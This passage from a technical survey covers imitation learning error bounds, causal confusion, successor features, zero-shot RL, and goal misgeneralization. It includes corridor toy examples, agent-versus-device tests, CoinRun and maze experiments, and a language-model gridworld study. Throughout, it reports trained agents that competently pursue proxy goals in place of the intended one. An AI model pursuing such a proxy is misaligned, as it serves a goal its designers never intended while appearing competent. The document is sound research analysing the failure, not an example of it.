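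If each step has its own parameters, log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic dependence returns. DAgger can still help with such policies by replacing R with u. If the steps share parameters, as they do in nearly all practical work, Foster and colleagues construct problems where no method beats a loss of order T/n, even when u = 1 and the method can query the expert. If the expert randomises, the loss falls more slowly, as 1/√n, and when every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² in the worst case.

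The problem is even worse when the demonstrations are noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that with a noisy expert, every offline imitation method has a worst-case penalty that grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Continuous actions

An imitator that sets a steering angle almost never matches the expert exactly, as it could if it were choosing between "left" and "right". Its probability of disagreement is therefore 1, even when its errors are small, and the bound above is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look harmless.

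Their first theorem assumes that the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and that the learner does not know the dynamics. The system is *exponentially stable* with and without the expert in control, so the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly. The imitator must also be smooth and respond only to the current state, and any noise it adds must not depend on that state. For some problems that meet these conditions, an algorithm can achieve an error of order ε_n on the expert's states, but every imitator of this type has, in some instance, an execution error of at least a constant times 1.05^T ε_n, up to a ceiling. At T = 100, 1.05^T is about 130.

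The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In the relevant part of the task, the expert always keeps one coordinate of the state at 0, but the imitator's small errors push it away from 0. Let a be the strength of the imitator's response to such a deviation. In one setting of the construction, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 + a in the first system and by a − 0.9 in the second. The expert would use a = −1.4 in the first and a = 0.9 in the second, but the demonstrations never include these responses. Deviations shrink only if a is below −0.4 in the first system and above −0.1 in the second, so no single value works for both. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes deviations grow in size by a factor of 1.15 per step in both systems. An error of 0.001 then exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

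Taking no action would be safe in both systems. The first system is stable when left alone because its two coordinates are linked, but copying the expert's other actions cancels that link. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on such a system, execution cost rose during training while validation loss fell, and random actions outperformed every learned policy.

The result also covers offline reinforcement learning, because it doesn't depend on how the learner uses the log. If the system is unstable without the expert, the factor can be 2^T for every kind of policy. But these are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues found no horizon penalty in a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the system and its states are spread widely enough.

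A common way around the first theorem is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions and carries them out without checking the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable on its own, since errors die away while the policy isn't reacting to them. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that a policy that still decides at every step, but from past states, gets the same reduction in compounding error. This casts doubt on the natural explanation that chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions.

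How often real systems damp errors is an empirical question. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured how action errors spread from individual states and found few states that could confidently be called stable. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) bounds a robot's failures by its validation loss multiplied by an amplification factor. This factor depends on the settings of the low-level controller, so choosing settings by validation loss alone can favour the wrong ones.

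### Copying the brake light

Besides making random slips or small inaccuracies, an imitator can learn the wrong reason for the expert's actions. Suppose a driver makes a 100-step trip and brakes for ten steps in a row because of a pedestrian. A dashboard light is on whenever the previous action was braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" predicts 98 of the 100 actions, missing only the first braking step and the first step after braking ends. If this rule controls the car, the car never brakes, because the light starts off and only braking turns it on.

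The light is a proxy for the pedestrian, and it accompanies the expert's braking only because the expert is driving. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine studied this failure in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They trained identical networks on two versions of the same demonstrations, an "original" version and a "confounded" version that added the expert's previous action to the input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen.

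All policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. With enough demonstrations, the original policy approached the expert's score, while the confounded policy needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower validation loss than the original but played worse. De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others, which used a realistic video game and in which some policies also received the car's past positions.

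| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on expert data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

History contains useful information about traffic, so this comparison does not prove that the policies copied past actions. The controlled tasks are stronger evidence, although the researchers added the misleading feature to those tasks themselves.

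Their remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of the input features, then find the subset that produces good behaviour. One way to find it is to run the policies and compare their total rewards, which uses reward information that plain imitation lacks. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes and came close to the original version's performance within tens of episodes. The other way is to ask the expert about states where policies using different subsets disagree. This worked in the control tasks with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds in one task and tens of thousands in the other to reach similar rewards, but it was ineffective in the Atari games. The method also needs features that separate causes from misleading signals. Performance dropped when the researchers mixed the features of one control task together.

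DAgger addresses the same problem because the imitator's own driving breaks the correlation. When the car approaches a pedestrian while the light is off, the expert labels the state "brake". *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where human experts looked to try to supply the missing information.

### The imitator and the planner away from the path

A planner that has learned a wrong reward also fails by the designer's standard, but it responds differently when a disturbance pushes it off course. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) describes the underlying distinction as predicting the future to reproduce observed behaviour versus predicting it to compare the consequences of actions.

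In the corridor, an expert always walks right from cell 0 to the cheese and dish at +5. An imitator whose table is indexed only by the agent's cell learns "right" for cells 0 to 4 and chooses a direction at random elsewhere. A planner learns that entering cell +5 is worth 1. After training, the cheese moves to −5 and a disturbance pushes each agent from cell 0 to cell −1. The planner replans and walks six cells to the dish. The imitator has no objective to plan toward, so it wanders until it reaches either the cheese or cell 0, from which it walks right to the dish. It reaches the cheese first with probability 1/5, so on average it earns more intended reward than the more competent planner, but only by chance.

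An imitator could instead detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators that may abstain partway through an episode when the dynamics have changed. In the corridor, an imitator that stopped at cell −1 would miss both the dish and the cheese it would otherwise have reached by accident.

The difference between the two agents depends on the demonstrations. If the expert had also started from cells −4 to −1 in training and walked right each time, the imitator would have learned to walk right from every cell. After the same push, it would walk to the dish, as the planner does, and its chance of reaching the cheese would be zero. If the proxy and the goal coincide in every demonstrated recovery, teaching an imitator to recover from mistakes also teaches it to return to the proxy.

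Zhang and colleagues collect such data without repeatedly querying the expert. They add random noise to the expert's actions while it demonstrates, so the log includes its corrections of the resulting deviations. With 100 demonstrations of the 100-step path and a 5 per cent chance of a forced slip at each step on the path, the log would contain several hundred returns from the grass instead of none. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of noise avoids exponential error growth even in systems that are unstable on their own, as long as the expert stabilises them. In a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly.

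The imitator learns to recover only from disturbances that appear in the log. If the effects of the two actions were swapped, it would still go the wrong way, as the agent with the 22-entry table did, but a planner that knows about the swap would not.

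## Successor features as a model of competence with a wrong goal

The planner that walks back to the dish after a push correctly predicts where its moves lead but has a wrong reward for arriving there. *Successor features* separate these two parts exactly, so one can change either and calculate what the agent does. The idea comes from Peter Dayan's *successor representation* (1993), which describes a state by how often the agent will later visit every other state under a fixed policy. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) replaced the list of states with a list of features, so the method works when there are too many states to list.

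### Expected features and goal weights

Suppose the reward for a move is a weighted sum of features of that move:

r(s,a,s′) = φ(s,a,s′)·w

The weights w are the same at every step, so they can move outside the expected sum of rewards. If φ₁ stands for the features of the first move, φ₂ for those of the second, and so on, the value of taking action a in state s and then following π is

Q^π(s,a) = E_π[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ^π(s,a)·w

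Each component of the successor feature vector ψ^π(s,a) is the discounted amount of one feature that the agent can expect to collect. Apart from the factor (1−γ), ψ is the occupancy measure added up by feature. The policy and the dynamics affect only ψ, and the goal affects only w.

Separating the first move from the rest gives a Bellman equation for ψ:

ψ^π(s,a) = E[ φ(s,a,s′) + γ ψ^π(s′,π(s′)) ]

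The features take the place of rewards here, so any method that learns values can also learn ψ without reward data. A separate regression of observed rewards on features estimates w.

In the corridor, the linear reward model has two features, one for entering the cheese's cell and one for entering the dish's cell. After the shift, the right-walking policy has successor features ψ = (0, 1) at cell 4, (0, 0.9) at cell 3 and (0, 0.656) at cell 0. The left-walking policy has ψ = (0.656, 0) at cell 0. In the training level, the two components of ψ were equal for every policy, so the values there depended only on w₁ + w₂.

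The intended weights are (1, 0). Suppose the regression produces (0.1, 0.9) instead, as it does when the dish feature is three times as large as the cheese feature during fitting. Walking left then has a value of 0.066 and walking right a value of 0.590, so the agent walks right and reaches the dish in five moves, the fewest possible. It gets no intended reward.

Both objects are equally far from cell 0, so the agent's direction there depends only on which weight is larger. The agent loses nothing with weights of (0.9, 0.1) but loses the entire 0.656 with weights of (0.49, 0.51).

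### Generalised policy improvement

An agent that receives a new goal doesn't have to learn a new policy from nothing. If it has stored ψ for several policies π₁, …, πₙ, one multiplication by the new w gives the value of each. In every state, the agent then takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

π(s) = argmax over a of maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s,a)·w

Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*. With both walks stored and w = (½,½), the agent goes to the nearer object from every cell, which neither stored policy does. If the values are exact, the combined policy is never worse than the best stored one, because the agent could commit to one stored policy after each move, and choosing again can only help. If the values are wrong by up to ε, each choice can lose up to 2ε, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

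A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. If each stored policy is optimal for some goal vector wⱼ, then for a new goal w

regret ≤ 2/(1−γ) × ( φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

where φ_max is the largest length of any feature vector. Two goals a distance d apart give rewards that differ by at most φ_max d per step, so a policy that is optimal for one loses little under the other when d is small. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 20. Since no return in the corridor exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if some stored goal lies within 0.05 of the new one, even when ε is 0.

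Barreto and colleagues include errors in the learned w in ε. For the weights (0.1, 0.9), the largest error in any value is 0.9, so the theorem allows a regret of 18 when the true figure is 0.656. The earlier regret decomposition is tighter. Written with successor features, it is

regret ≤ (ψ_left − ψ_right)·(w − ŵ) = (0.656, −0.656)·(0.9, −0.9) = 1.18

where ŵ stands for the learned weights. An error in the weights is harmless if the two policies collect the same amount of the features it affects.

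The theorem does not depend on where the goal vector came from. With ŵ as the task, the same inequality bounds the agent's regret under the proxy and so guarantees its competence at reaching dishes.

The method worked well in experiments with fixed dynamics. In a continuous four-room environment, the agent had to pick up good objects and avoid bad ones across 250 tasks, each with new object values. Its average return was more than twice that of a method that reuses old policies, which earned roughly twice the return of Q-learning. With a simulated robot arm, training on four target positions also improved performance on eight others. But the agent in the four-room environment relearned w from new rewards in every task, which an agent with a frozen w cannot do.

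### Errors in the predictions and in the weights

The corridor shows how errors in ψ and w combine. The table gives the intended return from cell 0 after the shift, for four versions of ψ and two versions of w.

| ψ after the shift | w = (1, 0) | w = (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | cheese, 0.656 | dish, 0 |
| All zeros, ties broken at random | wanders, 0.11 | wanders, 0.11 |
| Carried over from the training level | dish, 0 | dish, 0 |
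| Correct layout, but the level has swapped the two actions | dish, 0 | cheese, 0.656 |

If ψ is all zeros, every action has the same value whatever the weights are, so the agent acts aimlessly. Inconsistent errors in ψ can have a similar effect. For example, if they make the agent go left in cell 0 and right in cell −1, it moves back and forth between the two cells forever.

The carried-over ψ comes from a table indexed only by the agent's cell. It predicts that walking right will bring both cheese and dish, so an agent with the intended weights walks straight to the dish. An agent with correct predictions and the wrong weights takes the same path, so an observer can't tell from this one walk whether the predictions or the weights are wrong. Changing the weights would distinguish the two cases. With the correct ψ, the agent turns left when w changes from (0,1) to (1,0), but with the carried-over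 ψ it walks right in both cases.

In the last row, the wrong predictions and the wrong weights cancel, and the agent reaches the cheese by accident, as the agent with the 22-entry table did after the same swap. Correcting only the predictions would lower the intended return from 0.656 to 0, or from 0.11 to 0 for the wandering agent. An agent with the intended weights would gain from better predictions in every row.

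### The competence that the example assumes

The values (0.656, 0) and (0, 0.656) come from a calculation on the shifted layout. The example therefore assumes that the agent is still competent after the shift, without explaining why. An agent trained only in the original level has never seen the two features apart. To predict them separately, it needs either experience of other layouts or a network that happens to generalise correctly. An agent would learn a correct ψ and a wrong w if, for example, it explored many layouts without reward and then received reward labels only from the training level.

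An agent with a correct ψ can still perform poorly if it has stored too few policies. Suppose it has stored only the right-walking policy, with correct predictions for the shifted level. If w = (1,0), both actions have a value of 0 in every cell except −4, where one step left enters the cheese's cell. The agent wanders until it reaches either cell −4 or the dish, and its expected return is 0.15 instead of 0.656. If w = (0.1, 0.9), it walks directly to the dish. The agent therefore pursues the proxy competently but not the intended goal, because the one route it learned in training still leads to the dish.

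There can also be too few features to express the intended goal. In one version of the four-room experiment, Barreto and colleagues learned φ from data by fitting rewards across 20 tasks. In the corridor's training level, a single feature that records entry into any cell containing an object would fit every reward. After the shift, this feature's expected discounted amount is 0.656 in both directions, so no weight on it can express a preference for cheese.

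*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that, in general, ψ gives a policy's value only on tasks in the span of φ. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees extend to tasks outside the span. In this example, the agent behaves the same way whether the goal is the cheese or the dish, so any guarantee covering both goals has to allow for a loss of at least 0.328.

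### Representations for any reward

Newer methods replace the library of separate policies with one network. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2018), Borsa, Barreto and colleagues trained a network whose input includes a description of the policy, so that ψ can generalise across policies as well as states. In the usual version, a vector z specifies both the goal and the policy, and the agent takes the action that maximises ψ(s,a,z)·z.

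*Forward-backward representations* learn the features too. They approximate the discounted number of future visits to a state s⁺ by F(s,a,z)·B(s⁺)ρ(s⁺), where ρ is the distribution of states in the data. Multiplying by the reward and summing over s⁺ gives

Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)·z, with z = E_ρ[ r(s) B(s) ]

so F does the work of ψ and z that of w. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves that an exact representation of this kind yields an optimal policy for every reward function in the environment.

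In *zero-shot* reinforcement learning, an agent can pursue any reward without further training. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies forward-backward learning to humanoid control. After training without rewards in a simulator and on unlabelled behaviour data, its model can follow a given motion or maximise a given reward. The quality of the features still limits zero-shot methods. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) found that successor features could fail even when the underlying features described the state sensibly, for instance by its coordinates. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that features trained to predict the next state tend to collapse, which ruins zero-shot performance. It also reports that adding a simple penalty to keep the features orthogonal makes them competitive with more complicated methods.

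A wrong goal can enter when someone converts reward labels into z. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes this step for universal successor features as a linear regression of the reward on the features of labelled states. If all the labels come from the corridor's training level, this is the same underdetermined regression as before. With an exact forward-backward table, z would instead have a nonzero entry only for the state in which the agent has reached both objects at +5. The agent can't reach that state after the shift, so it would be indifferent between left and right. It would pursue the dish only if the representation encoded reaching a lone dish as similar to reaching both objects.

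Benchmarks for these methods specify the reward at test time, so their scores measure ψ but not whether an agent would have inferred the right w from ambiguous data. The benchmarks also usually keep the environment fixed. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such agents as trained for one fixed MDP.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the environment changes in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*. They trained agents on data from 30 maze layouts and tested them on 20 new ones. In another task, a simulated ant had to walk in wind from 16 directions during training and from 4 new directions during testing. The agents could not observe the layout or the wind directly.

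| Method | Maze, training | Maze, new | Ant, training | Ant, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| The same, with a label for each environment | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| Rotation-FB, which infers the environment | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

The ordinary method did no better than random movement in the mazes, even on the training layouts. Bobrin and colleagues attribute this to interference. From the same position, one layout requires going left and another requires going right, and a network that can't tell the layouts apart averages the two futures. Labels fixed this in familiar environments but didn't help in new ones. In these failures ψ is wrong even though the goal is right, and the agent behaves more like the one that wanders than the one that walks to the dish.

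Rotation-FB first adjusts F using a short record of random movement in the new environment, without rewards. The method needs about one full episode, and shorter records gave poor results. The record contains no information about the goal, so the same adjustment would make an agent with the wrong w better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Competence at many goals and at one

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether competence requires knowledge of the dynamics. They consider agents that receive a goal as input and choose actions accordingly. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal with at least (1−δ) times the best possible probability. The environment must be finite, with fixed transition probabilities and every state reachable from every other. Their theorem says that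 the agent's policy then determines each transition probability P to within

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

The proof recovers P from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose a door closes again after each opening, and an attempt to open it succeeds with probability 0.4. The agent must choose between getting at most k successes in its next 50 attempts and getting more than k, and it signals its choice with its first action. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so as k increases, it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 20, which gives the estimate 20/50 = 0.4. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.073.

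In tests on a random environment with 20 states, the average error of the recovered model shrank like 1/√n, although the agents failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below ½, and to agents that can't fully observe the state. He also showed that choices between two sequences are enough for deterministic agents. He cautions that, in the partially observable case, an agent can be optimal on the goals while moving mostly at random, because the goals have no time limit and the agent only has to know the odds when it makes its first choice.

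None of this shows that an agent trained on one goal has a model of its environment, even if it is skilled at reaching that goal. An agent that always walks right takes the same action whatever goal it is given, and would behave the same if the cells to its left didn't exist. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. A single-goal agent may still have learned a model, as the planner in the corridor has.

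The theorem also applies only to the environment where the agent is competent. The agent cannot reach the shifted layout from the training layout, so competence in one determines nothing about the other. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, including which variables cause which.

The theorem also does not identify what an agent wants, because it takes the goal as given. An agent that walks to the dish when asked for the cheese has a failure rate of 1 on that request, so it violates the theorem's assumption even if it predicts perfectly where every move leads.

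## Competent pursuit of a proxy or incoherent failure

When an agent misses the cheese, an observer sees only its moves. Calling the miss goal misgeneralization requires evidence that the moves served some other goal. Langosco and colleagues look for that evidence by asking whether a reward function that the agent maximises explains its path better than a fixed rule that it follows. They take this comparison from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

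### Two explanations of one path

A *device* is a rule that turns what a system observes into an action. An *agent* is a reward function plus the assumption that the system maximises it, with occasional errors. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground, so the stone is a device. "It plays to win" describes a strong Go program far more briefly than a list of its network weights, so the program is an agent. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

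Let τ be a path, the sequence of states and actions. Each kind of explanation is a mixture, with prior weights η over its members:

p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) p(τ|R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ η(d) p(τ|d), summed over devices d

If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(agent|τ) = p_agt(τ) / [p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)]

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment combined with p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), on average over the policy's paths, meaning that the paths are more probable under the agent model than under the device model. The reward functions R with the largest η(R) p(τ|R) fit the paths best.

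In the shifted corridor, with the cheese at −5 and the dish at +5, the system walks right five times. If it is an agent, its goal is either the cheese or the dish, and it steps the wrong way with an unknown probability ε, uniform on [0, 1]. A dish-seeker then produces this walk with probability ∫₀¹(1−ε)⁵dε = 1/6. A cheese-seeker would have to step the wrong way every time, but it also gets 1/6 because ε can be close to 1. Capping ε at ½ makes the walk much less likely for a cheese-seeker but leaves the average over the two goals at 1/6. If the system is a device, it steps right with an unknown fixed probability q, also uniform on [0, 1], and produces the walk with probability ∫₀¹q⁵dq = 1/6. So p(agent) is ½, and a single straight walk does not show whether the system is an agent or a device.

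If we swap the cheese and the dish and the agent walks left, its two walks together have probability 1/11 under the agent mixture and ∫q⁵(1−q)⁵dq = 1/2,772 under the devices, and p(agent) rises to 0.996. The second level matters because reaching the same goal there requires a different action.

Marklund and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as "low reward". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) omits the mixtures and requires the agent to be robustly capable with respect to the wrong goal on the new distribution.

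### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation on a 20 × 20 grid with four actions. They did not train agents for it. They constructed paths that imitate what a policy might do after learning to reach a fixed cell g:

- In distribution: the shortest path to g, where the goal still is.
- Goal misgeneralization: the shortest path to g, although the goal has moved.
- Capability failure: random moves for 50 steps, unless the path crosses the one route memorised in training, which it then follows to g.
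- Robust: the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is.

The candidate goals were all accessible cells, equally weighted. The devices reacted to the type of cell in front of them.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | p(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

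Lower numbers mean a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing path the gap is 15.9, a factor of about eight million in probability. The gap is lower for the capability failure mainly because neither explanation works. Fifty uniformly random choices among four actions have a negative log probability of 50 × log 4 = 69.3, so the devices did about as well as guessing.

This confirms that the calculation finds a goal that someone has built in, but it isn't evidence about what trained networks do. For their trained agents, Langosco and colleagues proposed a plausible proxy and looked at the behaviour, but did not compute the mixtures.

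Orseau and colleagues had tested a wider range of paths. Their method classified a system that ran in circles and one that turned whenever it met a wall as devices. It still classified a system as an agent when the system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

### The first trained examples

Langosco and colleagues present their agents as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained the agents from pixels with PPO, usually on 100,000 generated levels.

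In CoinRun, agents received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers counted two failures separately: dying or getting stuck in ordinary levels, and reaching the end without the coin in levels where its position was random. Randomising the coin's position in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the second failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by chance. Even agents trained with no randomised coins missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so it seems to have had some influence on them.

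In one maze variant, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position over a larger region during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

In the other maze variant, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training reward is consistent with both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found that changing only the random seed could change such a preference, so the 89 per cent is more a result about particular agents than about colour and shape.

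In Keys and Chests, the agent is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen. This behavior also fits the proxy goal of collecting keys, though to an onlooker the agent would seem stuck.

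In their last experiment, Langosco and colleagues returned to CoinRun to test which proxy the agent had learned. PPO trains two networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimates were high at the end of the level, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value just before the wall, but the actor walked through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The two networks had learned different proxies, something like "be at the wall" for the critic and "move right" for the actor.

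### What keeps a failure coherent

Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for this failure. Training must be varied enough for the learner to acquire robust skills, and the proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not later. With the detail added by the corridor, four conditions favour competent pursuit of a proxy. Even together they do not guarantee it, since the learner may still learn the intended goal.

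Training has to cover enough layouts for the agent to remain competent after the shift. With too little variety, reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that memorise action sequences. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent on a single layout of DistShift, a small grid with lava. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but capability failure seems the better label because a stuck agent shows no sign of competently pursuing anything. In CoinRun, by contrast, agents learn to pursue a proxy competently because the training levels vary in everything except the coin's position.

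The dynamics also have to stay the same, unless the agent knows how they have changed. Suppose the new corridor swaps the effects of the two actions in odd-numbered cells only. The agent with the 22-entry table chooses "right" in cell 0 and moves to cell 1, where "right" takes it back to cell 0. It moves between these two cells forever and never reaches either goal. After 20 such moves, the formal test gives a p(agent) of about 1 in 185,000, because half the moves lead away from either goal, while "always press right" predicts every action.

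An agent can competently pursue a proxy only if the proxy still exists in the new level in a form the agent can recognise. If the designer removes the dish and leaves the cheese at −5, a planner that values only dishes assigns 0 to every move. With random tie-breaking, it wanders and reaches the cheese often enough to get an expected intended return of 0.11, compared with 0 when the dish was there. A directional proxy, such as moving right, is harder to remove because every level has a right-hand side.

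Finally, the agent must be able to have the wrong goal and still keep its skill. Successor features are the clearest example, because the predictions ψ can be correct while the weights w are wrong. By contrast, an imitator that has stored a route as a list of actions has no separate goal and skill, so it loses both when it is pushed off the path.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs of such a separation inside a CoinRun agent. They trained a second policy in the test levels to decide when an expert should take over. Given the raw image, this policy called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. Given only the agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent, mostly near ledges,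 where coins often lay. The features apparently contained what the agent needed for jumping and nothing about the coin. This is hard to reconcile with the slight influence of the coin that Langosco and colleagues measured, unless that influence is too weak for the second policy to use or the two sets of agents differ.

In the same experiments, Trinh and colleagues also let the agent ask for help whenever its choice of action was uncertain. It asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and asking at random moments worked better. An agent that competently pursues a proxy may not be uncertain about its actions, so this method can fail to prompt a request for help when the agent needs it.

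Some planning agents fall between the two kinds of failure because they pursue a definite target but behave incoherently. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes agents that generate their own target states and then pursue unreachable ones, which often makes their actions erratic. Teaching these agents to reject infeasible targets improved performance considerably, which suggests that choosing a goal can depend on skill.

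### Objections to attributing a goal

The verdict depends on which explanations the observer allows. In the two-level corrider example, p(agent) was 0.996, but the devices' behaviour could not depend on the dish's position. If a device may use one probability of going right when the dish is to the right and another when it is to the left, the device likelihood rises from 1/2,772 to 1/36 and p(agent) drops to 0.77, because "step towards the dish" is a simple rule as well as a goal.

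Orseau and colleagues report a reversal of this kind for a path that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. Agents with a single fixed goal explain the path worse than devices do, with a negative log likelihood of 92.1 against 64.5. When the mixture includes agents that may switch goals, the agents' figure falls to 30.3 and the path is classified as an agent's rather than a device's. Orseau and colleagues therefore call their definition relative. Langosco and colleagues add that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

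The result depends more on which devices are considered than on the prior weights. Lowering a goal's weight imposes a fixed, one-time penalty, while each further move that the goal predicts well adds evidence for it. To reverse the conclusion about the misgeneralizing gridworld path, the weight of g would have to shrink by a factor of about eight million. But if the devices include every possible program, one of them plans a route to g, and no amount of data can then favor agents by more than a fixed margin, set by the length of that planner's description. A high p(agent) therefore means that no device in some limited set explains the path as well, and the set has to be stated.

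Another objection is that almost any behaviour maximises some reward, since an agent is optimal if it gets a reward of 1 for whatever it was going to do. The definition guards against this by restricting the candidate rewards and dividing the prior weight among them. With four balloons as the only candidate goals, running in circles has a negative log likelihood of 37.5 under the agent model and 18.0 under the device model, so the device model fits better. Prediction in new situations is a stricter check, and Brown and Young's 89.7 per cent accuracy on held-out choices is the best evidence of this kind from trained maze agents.

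In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. In their maze example, if there is no cheese, every strategy is equally good at getting it, so wandering looks the same as seeking cheese. Even when there is cheese, the path does not show whether the goal is that piece, any piece, or an end to hunger.

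The no-cheese case is only a minor problem for the test used here, because a goal that makes all moves equally good predicts them no better than chance and gains no support. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow that a measure by Everitt and colleagues, which estimates what an agent can do and then how fully it uses that ability, could in theory handle some such cases. Fine distinctions between goals remain a problem. The permeable wall separated "move right" from "reach the wall", and another level could separate the next pair, but no finite set of levels separates them all. A designer can accept this if the remaining candidate goals predict the same behaviour in the levels that matter. Orseau and colleagues would probably accept the conclusion, since they already describe their probability as subjective.

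The actor and critic disagreed in the wall experiment, which also raises doubts about speaking of *the* goal an agent has learned. The definition avoids this problem because it depends only on paths, which the actor alone produces. This is enough to describe a frozen policy but not to predict the effects of further training, because the critic's values help shape the actor's later updates. Langosco and colleagues also conclude that a critic with the correct values might still leave the actor with a wrong goal.

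### Tests on language models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, which counts against a directional proxy like the one in CoinRun.

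When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. But it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of those runs, so the pull towards this proxy rarely displaced the intended goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned an association in training, where keys usually mean progress in a game.

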